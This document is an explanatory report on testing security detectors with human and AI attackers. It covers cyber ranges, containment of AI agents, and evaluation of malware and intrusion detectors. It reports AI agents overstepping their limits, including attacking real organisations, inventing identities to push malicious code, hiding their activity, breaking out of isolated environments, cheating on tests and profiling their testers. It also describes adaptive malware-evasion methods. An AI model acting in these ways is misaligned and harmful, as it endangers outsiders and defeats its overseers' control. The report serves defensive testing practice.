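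Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. Training makes the choices that led to a success more likely next time, so the model gradually becomes a specialist. Training takes many attempts, so it is practical only against a copy of the system that the tester can query freely. The trained attacker then takes few resources to use. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on simulated networks. One comparison found that the most capable attackers came from combining reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search, which produces new attackers from the best of the previous generation. But these attackers chose from short lists of abstract actions on networks of a few dozen machines at most, and their skills don't carry over to real networks.

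An agent uses real tools to carry out a whole attack over many steps. *AgentTrap* (2026) divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and uses the results of each action to inform the next plan. In *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), Mamun, Gaber and colleagues built such an agent and tested it on an isolated Windows network. One model plans a task, an executor carries it out, and a judge model checks the evidence against a condition written in advance, such as whether the agent has read a protected file. After each verdict, the planner moves on, tries another way or stops. The researchers divided one intrusion into nine tasks and another into ten, so that an agent that got halfway would receive partial credit.

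The agent ran under three conditions: with complete freedom, with a plan it had written for itself, and with a plan written by experts. The experts' plan led to the highest completion rates. The agent still failed often in all three, mostly because of badly formed commands, an unstable test environment and mishandled passwords.

### AI against professionals on a live network

Lin and colleagues had AI agents attack the same university network as their ten professionals. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor model that assigns work to up to eight sub-agents at a time, and a separate component that checks findings before submitting them. It ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten, to match the time they had asked the professionals to spend. They gave each finding points for technical difficulty and severity.

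One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, with 95.2 points against 111.4 for the best professional. Nine of its 11 reports were valid. It used a mix of models from several companies and cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. The $18 an hour in the paper's abstract is for a different version, which ran on GPT-5 alone. That version came seventh, and only six of its 11 reports were valid. Neither price includes the researcher who watched every run, ready to stop it, or the university employee who monitored the network.

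Second place also depends on the scoring, since the better version would have come third by number of valid findings. With ten people and one run of each version, the study is too small to show that a difference of a few points is real. But it does show that an AI agent could work at the level of good professionals on a real network at the end of 2025.

The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two inside OpenAI's Codex, and none inside a research agent called CyAgent. Anthropic's Claude Code refused the task. A low success rate may just mean that the tester put a good model into a poor agent, so readers of a test report need to know which agent was used as well as which model.

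Nobody was actively defending the network. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have stopped. The study measured how well people and agents find weaknesses, but the bank can't use it to estimate how often those attackers would have been caught.

### The UK institute's cyber ranges

The strongest results of 2026 come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It uses cyber ranges, which are isolated imitations of computer networks built for attack and defence exercises. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range's 32-step attack. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to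 complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had planted weaknesses in these networks, which had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI then spent five months working with the security company SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger protection and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2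 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Besides trying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen any of this behavior on its earlier ranges. It undercuts an objection to the earlier results, that AI attackers succeed only because someone has left a weakness for them to find.

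*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits of the test that AISI reported. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alerts. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well on the range. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off, whereas a criminal using the public version of the model would have to get past them.

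### Attackers against active defenders

Alias Robotics, which sells security AI, has run some of the few tests in which the defence responds. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, from Alias Robotics and a supplier of cyber ranges, ran an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender. On a military-style network, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none against one built on Claude Opus 4.6. On a company network, the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker's progress by a factor of three.

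The company's own smaller model did badly as a defender on the company network. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude, but it failed to change passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. A test that measured only detection would have wrongly ranked the smaller model above Claude.

Balassone and colleagues, largely the same team, followed this with 20 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five known state-backed hacking groups. The AI defender had a 30-minute head start. The attackers broke into the company network in all 10 runs against it and into the military network in none of the 10, regardless of which group they imitated or which of two defender models they faced. The design of the network therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of attacker or defender.

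Each run lasted only about six hours, which may also have affected the result. In the group's earlier work, an attacker facing no defender needed about 48 cumulative hours to take the whole military network, compared with 4 for the company one. The researchers reply that the attackers had run out of routes and were repeating the same scans well before the end. That is a fair point, but a few six-hour runs without a defender would have shown whether time was a factor.

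### What AI attackers still miss

Eight of Lin's ten professionals found that they could take control of Windows machines through a remote-control page in a web browser. ARTEMIS, which worked by text commands, struggled with the page, reported some minor faults in it and moved on. Using text commands helped ARTEMIS on an older server, though. The professionals gave up when their browsers refused to load the server's outdated page, but ARTEMIS got in.

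More often, ARTEMIS failed to identify what was worth pursuing. When the researchers gave it hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each at least once, so it had the skill to exploit them. The best professionals tended to probe further after a first success, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported the finding and moved on. ARTEMIS ran on 2025 models, and the Zero Energy runs suggest that newer ones are much more persistent.

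A more important gap for testing a detector is that AI attackers can be noisy. *StealthBench* (2026) sorts the careless behaviour of security agents into six kinds, including leaking passwords they have found, setting off monitoring systems with too many requests, and scanning broadly when a single check would do. If the attacker in a test behaves like this, the detection rate will be high, but that is little evidence that the detector would catch a careful human intruder. The tester should report how many requests the attacker made and include at least some quiet attacks led by people.

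AI attackers also depend on the responses they get, and *AgentTrap* points out that a defender can exploit this by planting decoys and false information. Such a defence might do very well against today's agents but much worse against an experienced person who recognises the decoys.

Owners who ask for an imitation of a particular hacking group may get only an approximate one. In the ten successful runs by Balassone and colleagues, 55% to 80% of the techniques the AI used matched the documented habits of the group it was imitating. In eight of those runs, it also took over the defender's own management software and used it to control machines, a technique found in none of the groups' profiles. Such an attack is well worth testing, but it doesn't show how the owner would fare against the real group.

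A public model may refuse to attack, as Claude Code did, or may hold back in ways that are harder to see, which makes the test understate the threat. Criminals can avoid this by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. AISI found that in mid-2026 the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks. The bank's threat model should therefore assume that criminals will soon be able to do whatever the leading models can do now.

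### How an attacker exploits a weak judge

ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had returned the standard code for a successful request, but the page was the login form again. A judge that checked only the code would have recorded a break-in, although a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately that the login had failed.

Search and reinforcement learning make such errors worse, because they favour whatever the judge rewards. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attacks. A person who makes 20 failed attempts will probably get no false success, but a program that makes 1,000 will get about ten. The program will then build its next attempts on those ten, and may end up learning little more than how to fool the judge.

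Agents also take shortcuts the tester didn't intend. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of AISI cyber tests did so, some by means the rules expressly prohibited. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents look up published solutions to the exercises. An attack that breaks the rules may still reveal a real weakness, so the tester should record it but not count it towards the success rate.

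The best protection is to base the verdict on evidence that the attacker can't produce by itself. For the bank, that evidence is the mail server's delivery record, never the attacker model's account of what happened. When the judge has to be a model, people should check a sample of its verdicts, including failures. Mamun and colleagues used the same model as planner and judge. They checked every verdict by hand, but only in the runs with expert-written plans, so their check gives little evidence about the runs in which the agent had more freedom and more ways to go wrong.

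### When to combine them

One source of attacks is sometimes enough. If the bank has changed a single rule and wants to know whether last month's attacks still fail, it can find out within the hour by running a script, and using people or AI would only add cost. To find out whether a caller could persuade an analyst to release a held message, the bank needs a person.

A mix of attackers is worth paying for when the owner doesn't know where the weaknesses are. The best evidence is the university study, in which ARTEMIS and the professionals each found things the other missed. The results with expert-written plans also support this. AISI has also tried a combination on its own research platform. Over two weeks, its staff used several leading models to look for faulty settings in a staging copy, and they found and fixed several real problems.

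The bank divides the work among a script, four testers and an AI model. The script sends the recent phishing and the harmless mail for the first two limits in the pass mark, and files the false reports for the poisoning test. The bank can rerun it after every monthly retraining. In the fully informed phase, two testers run an attacker loop against the copy of the filter and study which changes work and why. In the criminal phase, the other two testers get an AI model, because real criminals have one. The model writes most of the messages for the 150 campaigns based on known techniques, and the testers devise the remaining 50. The AI model's practice queries count towards the budget in the threat model.

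A tester approves every message before it goes out. AI attackers need this kind of supervision because they can act outside the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents did this. The bank budgets for the tester's time as well as the computing.

The bank also reports the results for each source separately. If 10 of the 150 AI-written campaigns and 25 of the 50 devised by people succeed, the overall rate is 17.5%, well below the 30% limit. But half of the campaigns devised by people succeeded, and the bank should know that before it releases the filter.

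The sources help most when the testers use findings from one in the others. Suppose a tester discovers that the filter misreads messages laid out as calendar invitations. The AI model can then write several hundred variants to test how far the weakness extends. The testers add the variants that get through to the script, which the bank reruns after the supplier's repair and after each later retraining.

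## Building a test environment that is realistic and contained

The bank now needs a test environment in which to run the attacks. The results will be misleading if this environment differs too much from the bank's real systems, and a simulated attack can damage those systems if the two are connected.

### Four places to run a test

Testers can replay recorded data, build a cyber range, run a shadow copy (which receives live traffic but can't block or delete anything), or attack the production system itself.

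| Environment | What it reveals | What it misses | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Detection and false alarms on past events, the same way every time | How attackers react when the system blocks them | Leaks of private data in the recordings |
| Cyber range | A whole attack, including the system's automatic responses | False alarms caused by real users | Quirks of the range distort the results; an attacker gets out |
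| Shadow copy | False alarms on today's real traffic | What happens when the system acts on its verdicts | Private data now sits in a second place |
| Production | The whole defence, including staff | Attacks too dangerous to try on live systems | Harm to customers and staff |

Recorded data can also hide speed problems, because the system does not have to process it in real time. In one early experiment, a network monitor lost 42% of the traffic when its computer was heavily loaded. A shadow copy has to keep up with live traffic, but it does not give a detection rate by itself. Nobody knows which live messages are attacks that it missed, so testers have to add their own attacks. Production is the most realistic environment, which is why supervisors of large banks use it for threat-led tests.

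The bank uses all four. It replays recorded mail to check the first two limits in its pass mark, then runs a shadow copy for a week to check the false alarm rate. The fully informed testers work on an isolated copy, in effect a very small cyber range. The criminal phase runs on the live mail system, but only mail to a few test inboxes goes through the new filter. The bank runs the poisoning test on a separate copy, which it deletes afterwards, so that the false reports can't corrupt the filter it is about to release.

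### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998 and 1999, DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare research systems for detecting intrusions. To avoid attacking working Air Force computers or publishing real users' traffic, the laboratory measured the traffic of an Air Force base and imitated it on an isolated network. In *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues explain that the laboratory made a few computers look like thousands and used programs to simulate hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing websites and logging in to other machines.

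In 1998 the laboratory hid more than 300 attacks of 38 types in nine weeks of this traffic. The 1999 evaluation had more than 200 attacks of 58 types over five weeks, and added a Windows machine, attacks from inside the base and more stealthy attacks. Developers tuned their systems on training data and then searched new data for attacks. In 1998 the best systems found roughly 80% of the denial-of-service attacks and remote break-ins of types they had seen in training, but less than 25% of those of new types. The laboratory released its data, and more than 90 sites downloaded all or part of the 1998 set.

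McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) mainly criticizes the laboratory for publishing no evidence that its artificial traffic would set off false alarms as often as real traffic does. Real networks carry harmless traffic that looks suspicious, such as malformed packets, odd fragments and sudden floods from badly written software. Engineers call this crud, and the published accounts don't mention adding any to the artificial traffic.

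The simulated base also had very little network traffic. McHugh estimated it at a few tens of kilobits per second, compared with about 500 for a university building with 100 workstations. Lippmann and colleagues reply that the volume matched the small base they had measured. That justifies the low volume, but a busier site should still expect many more false alarms a day.

The choice of attacks was also a problem. The 1998 data contained 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine and only 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common attack in practice. A single detection rate for that mix is a poor guide to performance in the field. In the test phase, 45 attacks hit one machine and 28 hit another. A participant could have reduced false alarms by watching only the few machines under attack, though McHugh doesn't accuse anyone of doing so.

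McHugh admitted that these faults might not have changed the results, but argued that the laboratory had to show that they hadn't, for instance with a pilot study.

### How a range can flatter a detector

Three years later, Mahoney and Chan (2003) showed in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* that the faults mattered. They built a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It looked at a single byte of each packet that opened a connection and raised an alarm if it had never seen that value in training. The best version, which used the third byte of the sender's address, caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in 1999 had caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect.

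The detector worked because the simulated training traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, so almost any new address belonged to an attacker. The researchers also recorded traffic at a real university server, where it came from 24,924 outside addresses. When they mixed this real traffic into the simulation, the same detector caught no attacks.

The way testers build a range can create an artefact like this. Every packet carries a counter that falls by one at each router. In the DARPA data, the counter was one lower in many attack packets than in normal traffic, probably because the laboratory had generated the two on different machines, so a detector that used the counter was recognising the laboratory's equipment.

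Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into simulated traffic and recommend that others do the same. This removes many artefacts, but the recordings contain private data and may contain unlabelled attacks. Mahoney and Chan found 33 suspicious web requests in theirs. Lincoln Laboratory took another approach in LARIAT, a testbed from 2002. Its virtual users operate real browsers and office programs, so the traffic includes the quirks of real software, and a probabilistic model varies what each user does. The US military restricts access to LARIAT, so most researchers can't use it. A later simulator, LLSIM, runs on one computer but generates no packets, so it can't test a detector that reads them.

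A modern AI detector is at least as likely to exploit an artefact, because it learns whatever separates attacks from normal activity. One such artefact is the hidden identifier the bank uses to find and delete its test messages. If the filter can read that identifier, it may learn to associate it with phishing during a monthly retraining, and would then do very well on the next test. The bank should instead keep a private list of the test messages' IDs, since every email already has a unique message ID.

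The bank can use Mahoney and Chan's method to look for other artefacts. If a crude rule based on the sending server, message length or time of day can pick out the test attacks, the filter can too. Sending some harmless messages by the same route as the attacks removes the most obvious clue.

AI attackers can also pick up clues about who is testing them. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of AISI's recent research. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and what it learns about the testers is also a security leak.

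### The AISI incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two cyber ranges and had run a challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

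Most of the actions were part of a single agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. There were also attempts to send malicious files to real people, and one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but wrote that several attempts had come close and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them.

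The agents hadn't broken out of their sandbox, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack but set no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the challenge had no solution within its scope. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs with the right instructions. AISI couldn't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

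AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to tightening its controls on internet access, monitoring evaluations in real time, and reassessing the design of the evaluations and their environments. On 1 October it announced that it had made these changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

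The institute could then resume most of its evaluations, and described the work as a first phase. In August it had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour and to arrange an independent review by METR, which tests AI models. Better-behaved models are unlikely to solve the problem soon. In simulations AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

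### Other accidents that summer

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran a scenario in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the fictional company's name happened to match a real domain, and that the models had internet access by mistake. Some of them attacked the real site and got into its database. According to OpenAI, its model was told it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to treat any site it could reach as part of the exercise.

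The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* describes two more cases, both involving Claude. In one, malicious code reached the public internet and 15 systems downloaded it. In the other, a model failed to breach its assigned target, then scanned the internet and broke into a different one. Reuters reports that Anthropic paused external cyber testing of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed it in August with new safeguards.

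OpenAI's accident happened in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026) reports that the models found a way onto the internet and identified Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as a likely source of information about the test.

### Containing the attack

Attacking a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so testers need written permission from someone entitled to give it. The permission document should name the testers, systems, dates and kinds of attack, and give a phone number for anyone who notices something suspicious to call. It should also name the person responsible for what an AI attacker does.

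The list of permitted targets should use exact network addresses because a name may belong to someone else, and a firewall should enforce the list. Irregular normally checks its fictional names but still missed the match. It now recommends checking again before every run, since people constantly register new domains. Testers can avoid such matches by using a domain ending reserved for testing, such as .test, but the filter might then learn to treat that ending as a sign of phishing. The bank instead buys ordinary domains for its fake sign-in pages.

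The attacker's machine should be able to reach only the listed targets, so the testers install its tools beforehand. If the attacker model runs on a vendor's servers, the control program handles that connection, and the model's tools never need their own. The bank's AI attacker can't send email itself. The control program sends its messages for it, and only to test inboxes.

Credentials and data should be dummies wherever possible. The bank's test clerks have accounts that can't release payments, and the fake sign-in page stores only the test clerks' passwords. Recorded mail is harder to make safe, because deleting customers' names would change the text that the filter reads. The bank replaces the names with invented ones of the same form. If the test is part of a regulatory sandbox, the regulator must also protect any data and results it receives.

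Live monitoring is difficult because logs from a cyber test are full of attacks, so according to Irregular, ordinary security tools flag nearly everything, including what the model is supposed to do. Irregular's own incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Monitoring destinations is easier than monitoring behaviour, since any attempt to connect to an address that isn't on the approved list is a reason to stop the test. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. An agent can contact many people in that time, so the environment should block actions that affect outsiders instead of just reporting them.

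The plan specifies who may stop the test, and the environment must let them do so quickly. One command should cut the network connections, hold any queued mail and freeze the machines without erasing their logs. The testers should rehearse using it before the test begins, because an untested command may not work.

Clean-up starts between runs. AISI's later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left, so those runs weren't independent and their success rate is harder to interpret. After the last run, the bank closes the accounts, deletes the test messages and keeps them out of the supplier's next training data. It continues paying for the fake domains for a while so that a criminal can't take them over. If an attack has affected outsiders, the testers also need their help to clean up. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to remove what its agent had left and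 notify the users it had contacted.

### How much internet access to allow

Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. A model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is, and its developer may then release it with too few safeguards. AISI still wants realistic tests, but it no longer allows internet access by default and now requires a reason each time access is granted.

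Open access becomes hard to justify when there are many runs. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. If accidents happened independently in 1 of every 10,000 runs, a series of 5,000 would have about a 39% chance of at least one accident. Researchers watched every run in person in the university study of ARTEMIS, but that would be impractical for thousands of runs.

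The bank needs internet access less than AISI or Irregular did, because it is testing a filter, while they were measuring what a model can do. Its testers can give the attacker the tools and the public information about the clerks that a criminal would find online. This takes some work and may leave out something a criminal would have discovered, but it makes the test only slightly less realistic.

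Other tests can use local copies of the software sites and web pages that an attacker is likely to need. If that isn't enough, a gateway can let the attacker read from approved sites but not create accounts, post or upload. Such a gateway would have prevented the most serious actions in the AISI incident, which involved fake accounts, messages and files. Even a request to read a page can carry an attack or leak data, so the list of approved sites should be short.

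### Checklist before the first attack

The test leader should be able to answer yes to every question, with a record of who checked it and when.

1. Does the plan state which environment will produce each result?
2. Has someone tried to pick out the test attacks with a crude rule, and failed?
3. Is the false alarm rate on the test's harmless mail close to the rate on live mail in the shadow copy?
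4. Has the owner of every system in scope signed the authority, and does it cover the planned dates?
5. Has someone checked the target addresses and invented names again today?
6. Has a tester tried to reach a forbidden address from the attacker's machine, and failed?
7. Do an AI attacker's instructions state what is out of bounds, and has a person confirmed that the task can be solved within those limits?
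8. Are all the passwords and accounts within the attacker's reach dummies, or has someone approved each exception in writing?
9. Did a deliberate breach of the rules set off the monitor, and did the person on duty respond?
10. Have the testers rehearsed the stop procedure and recorded how long it took?
11. Can the testers restore the environment between runs, and does each clean-up task have a named owner?
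12. Does the team know whom to call if an attack reaches an outsider?

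## Testing detectors of malware, intrusions and deepfakes

A phishing message is still a phishing message after the bank's testers reword it, but malware changed to get past a detector may no longer run. Testers of malware, intrusion and deepfake detectors therefore check both whether the detector missed each simulated attack and whether the attack would still have worked.

### Changing the numbers or changing the attack

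A malware detector classifies a file using features, which are numbers that describe properties such as the file's size, the functions it calls and the permissions it requests. A tester with full access to the model can calculate which change to the features would turn the verdict from malicious to harmless. But the tester then needs a program that has the changed features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains that there is usually no way to calculate a program from its features. Different programs can share the same features, and some sets of features match no program.

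Suppose a detector uses only three features: whether a program writes to the disk, whether it connects to the internet, and how many system functions it calls. The calculated change may be to set "writes to the disk" to zero, but ransomware has to write to the disk to encrypt the victim's files, so this would disable the attack. The change may instead be to call one more system function, but that call usually needs other code around it, which changes other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features, and they can raise or lower the detector's score.

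Changes to network traffic are limited in similar ways. An intrusion detector might use a connection's packet count, byte count and average packet size. A tester who changes only the average has described a connection that can't exist, since the average is the byte count divided by the packet count. The altered traffic must also be able to carry the attacker's commands.

A face video is much easier to alter, because every pixel is already a number and changing one doesn't break the file. But an app may compress the video afterwards, and a fake that someone holds up to a camera also passes through a screen, the light in the room and a lens. Any of these can wipe out a fine pattern that would have fooled the model.

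*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that attackers can alter malware in many ways, some requiring more effort than others, and aren't limited to small changes. Research on images usually does assume small changes, because a person must not notice them. The victim of malware never looks at the program's bytes, so an attacker who has to change a thousand of them may be no worse off than one who changes ten.

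Tests on features alone are still useful as a quick first check. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some change to the features, within the same limits, would fool the model. But such a change doesn't guarantee that a real attack exists, so a test on features that succeeds every time shows that the model is fragile but doesn't measure how many working attacks would get through.

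### Four constraints on a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that an attack's designer should state. The table applies them to a harmless program that writes "hello" to a text file. The testers have trained a copy of the detector to treat this program as malicious.

| Constraint | Question | The "hello" program |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | What can the attacker alter automatically? | The testers may add material from ordinary programs but may not delete anything |
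| Preserved function | Does the attack still do its job? | An automated test runs the program and checks that the text file says "hello" |
| Plausibility | Would it look ordinary to a person who examined it? | An analyst compares it with ordinary small programs; a 300-megabyte version would fail |
| Survival of preprocessing | Does the change survive the steps before the model? | The testers send it through the same mail gateway as real attachments |

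Suppose an altered version meets the first three constraints, but the gateway strips out code that a program never uses. The detector then receives a file close to the original and flags it. If the testers had given the altered file directly to the model, they would have recorded an evasion that no real attacker could repeat.

Published attacks have failed in these ways. Pierazzi and colleagues describe one that only added entries to an Android app's list of contents, a change that a simple check for unused permissions could undo. Another may have changed what the apps did, which would explain why so many of them stopped working. The researchers' own attack adds working code from harmless apps to malicious ones. On a collection of 170,000 apps, the attack evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of that detector, and took a few minutes per app on average.

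### The clean baseline

A test of a detector has four stages. The testers measure the detector's performance without attacks, replay known attacks, let an attacker adapt to the detector, and test again after the owner has fixed the weaknesses they found.

In the first stage, the testers run ordinary malware and harmless files through the detector and record the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The usual mistake is to ignore the files' dates. Many researchers used to shuffle a collection of files, train the detector on one part and test it on the rest. If the collection covered three years, the detector trained on malware from the third year before it was tested on malware from the first, an advantage that no detector in use has.

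Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed how much this matters. Papers on Android malware were reporting F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, which is the share of flagged files that really are malicious, and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers argued that mistakes about time and about the share of malware had commonly inflated such scores. They tested three published detectors on 129,000 apps from a period of more than three years, using rules that remove both mistakes. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on a newer detector of the same name, states the rules as follows:

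1. Every training file is older than every test file.
2. All the test files come from the same period. Otherwise, a detector might separate old malware from new harmless apps by their age.
3. The share of malware in the test matches the share in real use. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% has an F1 of 0.92 if half the files are malicious, but only 0.77 if a tenth are.

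TESSERACT also replaced the single score with an average over time, called area under time. The tester measures performance P in each of N periods, takes the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring periods, and averages the midpoints:

AUT = [(P₁ + P₂)/2 + (P₂ + P₃)/2 + … + (Pₙ₋₁ + Pₙ)/2] / (N − 1)

A detector with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 in three successive periods has an AUT of 0.65. This average doesn't show the decline, so a report should also include the score for each period.

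Malware detectors can decay quickly after training. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained seven Android detectors and left them unchanged. Their average F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 80 in the first month and 27 over three years. Monthly retraining on 400 newly labelled apps raised the three-year figure to 50. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) warns that retrained detectors may not perform consistently.

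The loss can be small over shorter periods. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, collected 3.2 million Windows, Android, Linux and PDF files over 64 weeks. They trained a simple detector on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12, where it caught 94.48% of the malware at a false alarm rate of 1%. A tester can't tell from one result how well the detector will work in two years. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that a single snapshot of files can't show drift, however the tester splits it. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, offer a newer Android collection for testing detectors across growing gaps in time.

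### Files that every antivirus product missed

A detector that scores well on recent malware can still do poorly on the files that matter most, those that antivirus products miss at first. Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged at first. At least five unrelated products flagged each file a month or more later. On these files, the simple detector's score for precision across all detection rates, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.997 to 0.572.

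Part of this fall occurred because malware was rarer in the harder test, which lowers precision regardless of evasion. About 2% of its files were malicious, compared with half in the main test. A fairer comparison is the chance that the detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on the share of malware. That chance fell from 99.7% to 95.4%, so the detector ranked such pairs wrongly about 15 times as often. The evasive files were harder to detect, but the first pair of numbers overstates the difference.

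The detector did better on new malware families than on evasive files. The test period contained 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training data, and the precision score for them was 0.899, even though they made up a smaller share of their test than the evasive files did of theirs. An owner should therefore ask for separate results on new families and on files that other products missed.

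Even this harder set leaves out malware that the antivirus products never caught. Joyce and colleagues label a file harmless if no product flags it at the later scan, so correctly detecting such malware would count as a false alarm. They also discard files on which the products disagree too much, which removes some of the difficult cases.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) listed ten mistakes that can make a security system look better than it is, and found them widespread in research. They include using unrepresentative samples, labelling data wrongly, training on information from the test data, and testing only in a laboratory. A model may also rely on an irrelevant clue, such as the 29 outside addresses in the DARPA simulation. Buyers can still usefully ask whether any of these mistakes affected a supplier's figures.

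### Known attacks and adaptive attacks

In the second stage, the testers replay attacks that have fooled other detectors. This takes little time and finds obvious weaknesses, but it can make a detector look much stronger than it is.

McFadden and colleagues compared replaying stored attack files with letting the attacker adapt them to the target. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, REPLICANT, that adds harmless code to Android malware. REPLICANT was trained against a substitute detector and then attacked a different one, which returned only a verdict of malicious or harmless. Across 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, files that had evaded the substitute also evaded the target 43.3% of the time. When REPLICANT could keep adjusting each file over up to 20 attempts, the success rate per file rose to 78.8%. Against the detector DRMD, in the combinations where substitute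 and target differed most, the rate rose from 4.2% to 41.1%, so a tester who only replayed the stored files would have greatly overestimated DRMD's robustness.

Test results also depend on which adaptive attack is used. When the substitute closely resembled DRMD, an older attack evaded DRMD 25.2% of the time, while REPLICANT evaded it 90.2% of the time. The older attack chooses its changes by their effect on the substitute's score. This method worked badly against DRMD but about as well as REPLICANT against several other detectors. Testers should therefore try at least two attacks that choose their changes in different ways.

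Unskilled attackers can also do well. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) let five attackers add up to 100 fragments of harmless code to each malicious app. Against detectors without a special defence, an attacker who picked fragments blindly at random succeeded 62.3% of the time on average, while one with full knowledge of the detector succeeded 96.4% of the time. The limit of 100 fragments is generous, and the researchers call the experiment a stress test.

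Both studies calculated how each fragment would change the features instead of building and running every altered app, which made hundreds of thousands of trials possible. The fragments had been chosen in earlier work to keep the malware functional, but an owner should still build and run a sample of the successful files.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the attack is faulty. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) found that MalGuise, an attack that alters working Windows programs, beat their detector only 13% of the time. They then ran MalGuise on an older detector it was known to beat, and it succeeded over 90% of the time. This showed that the attack worked and that the low rate was due to the newer detector. Any test that finds few weaknesses should include a check like this.

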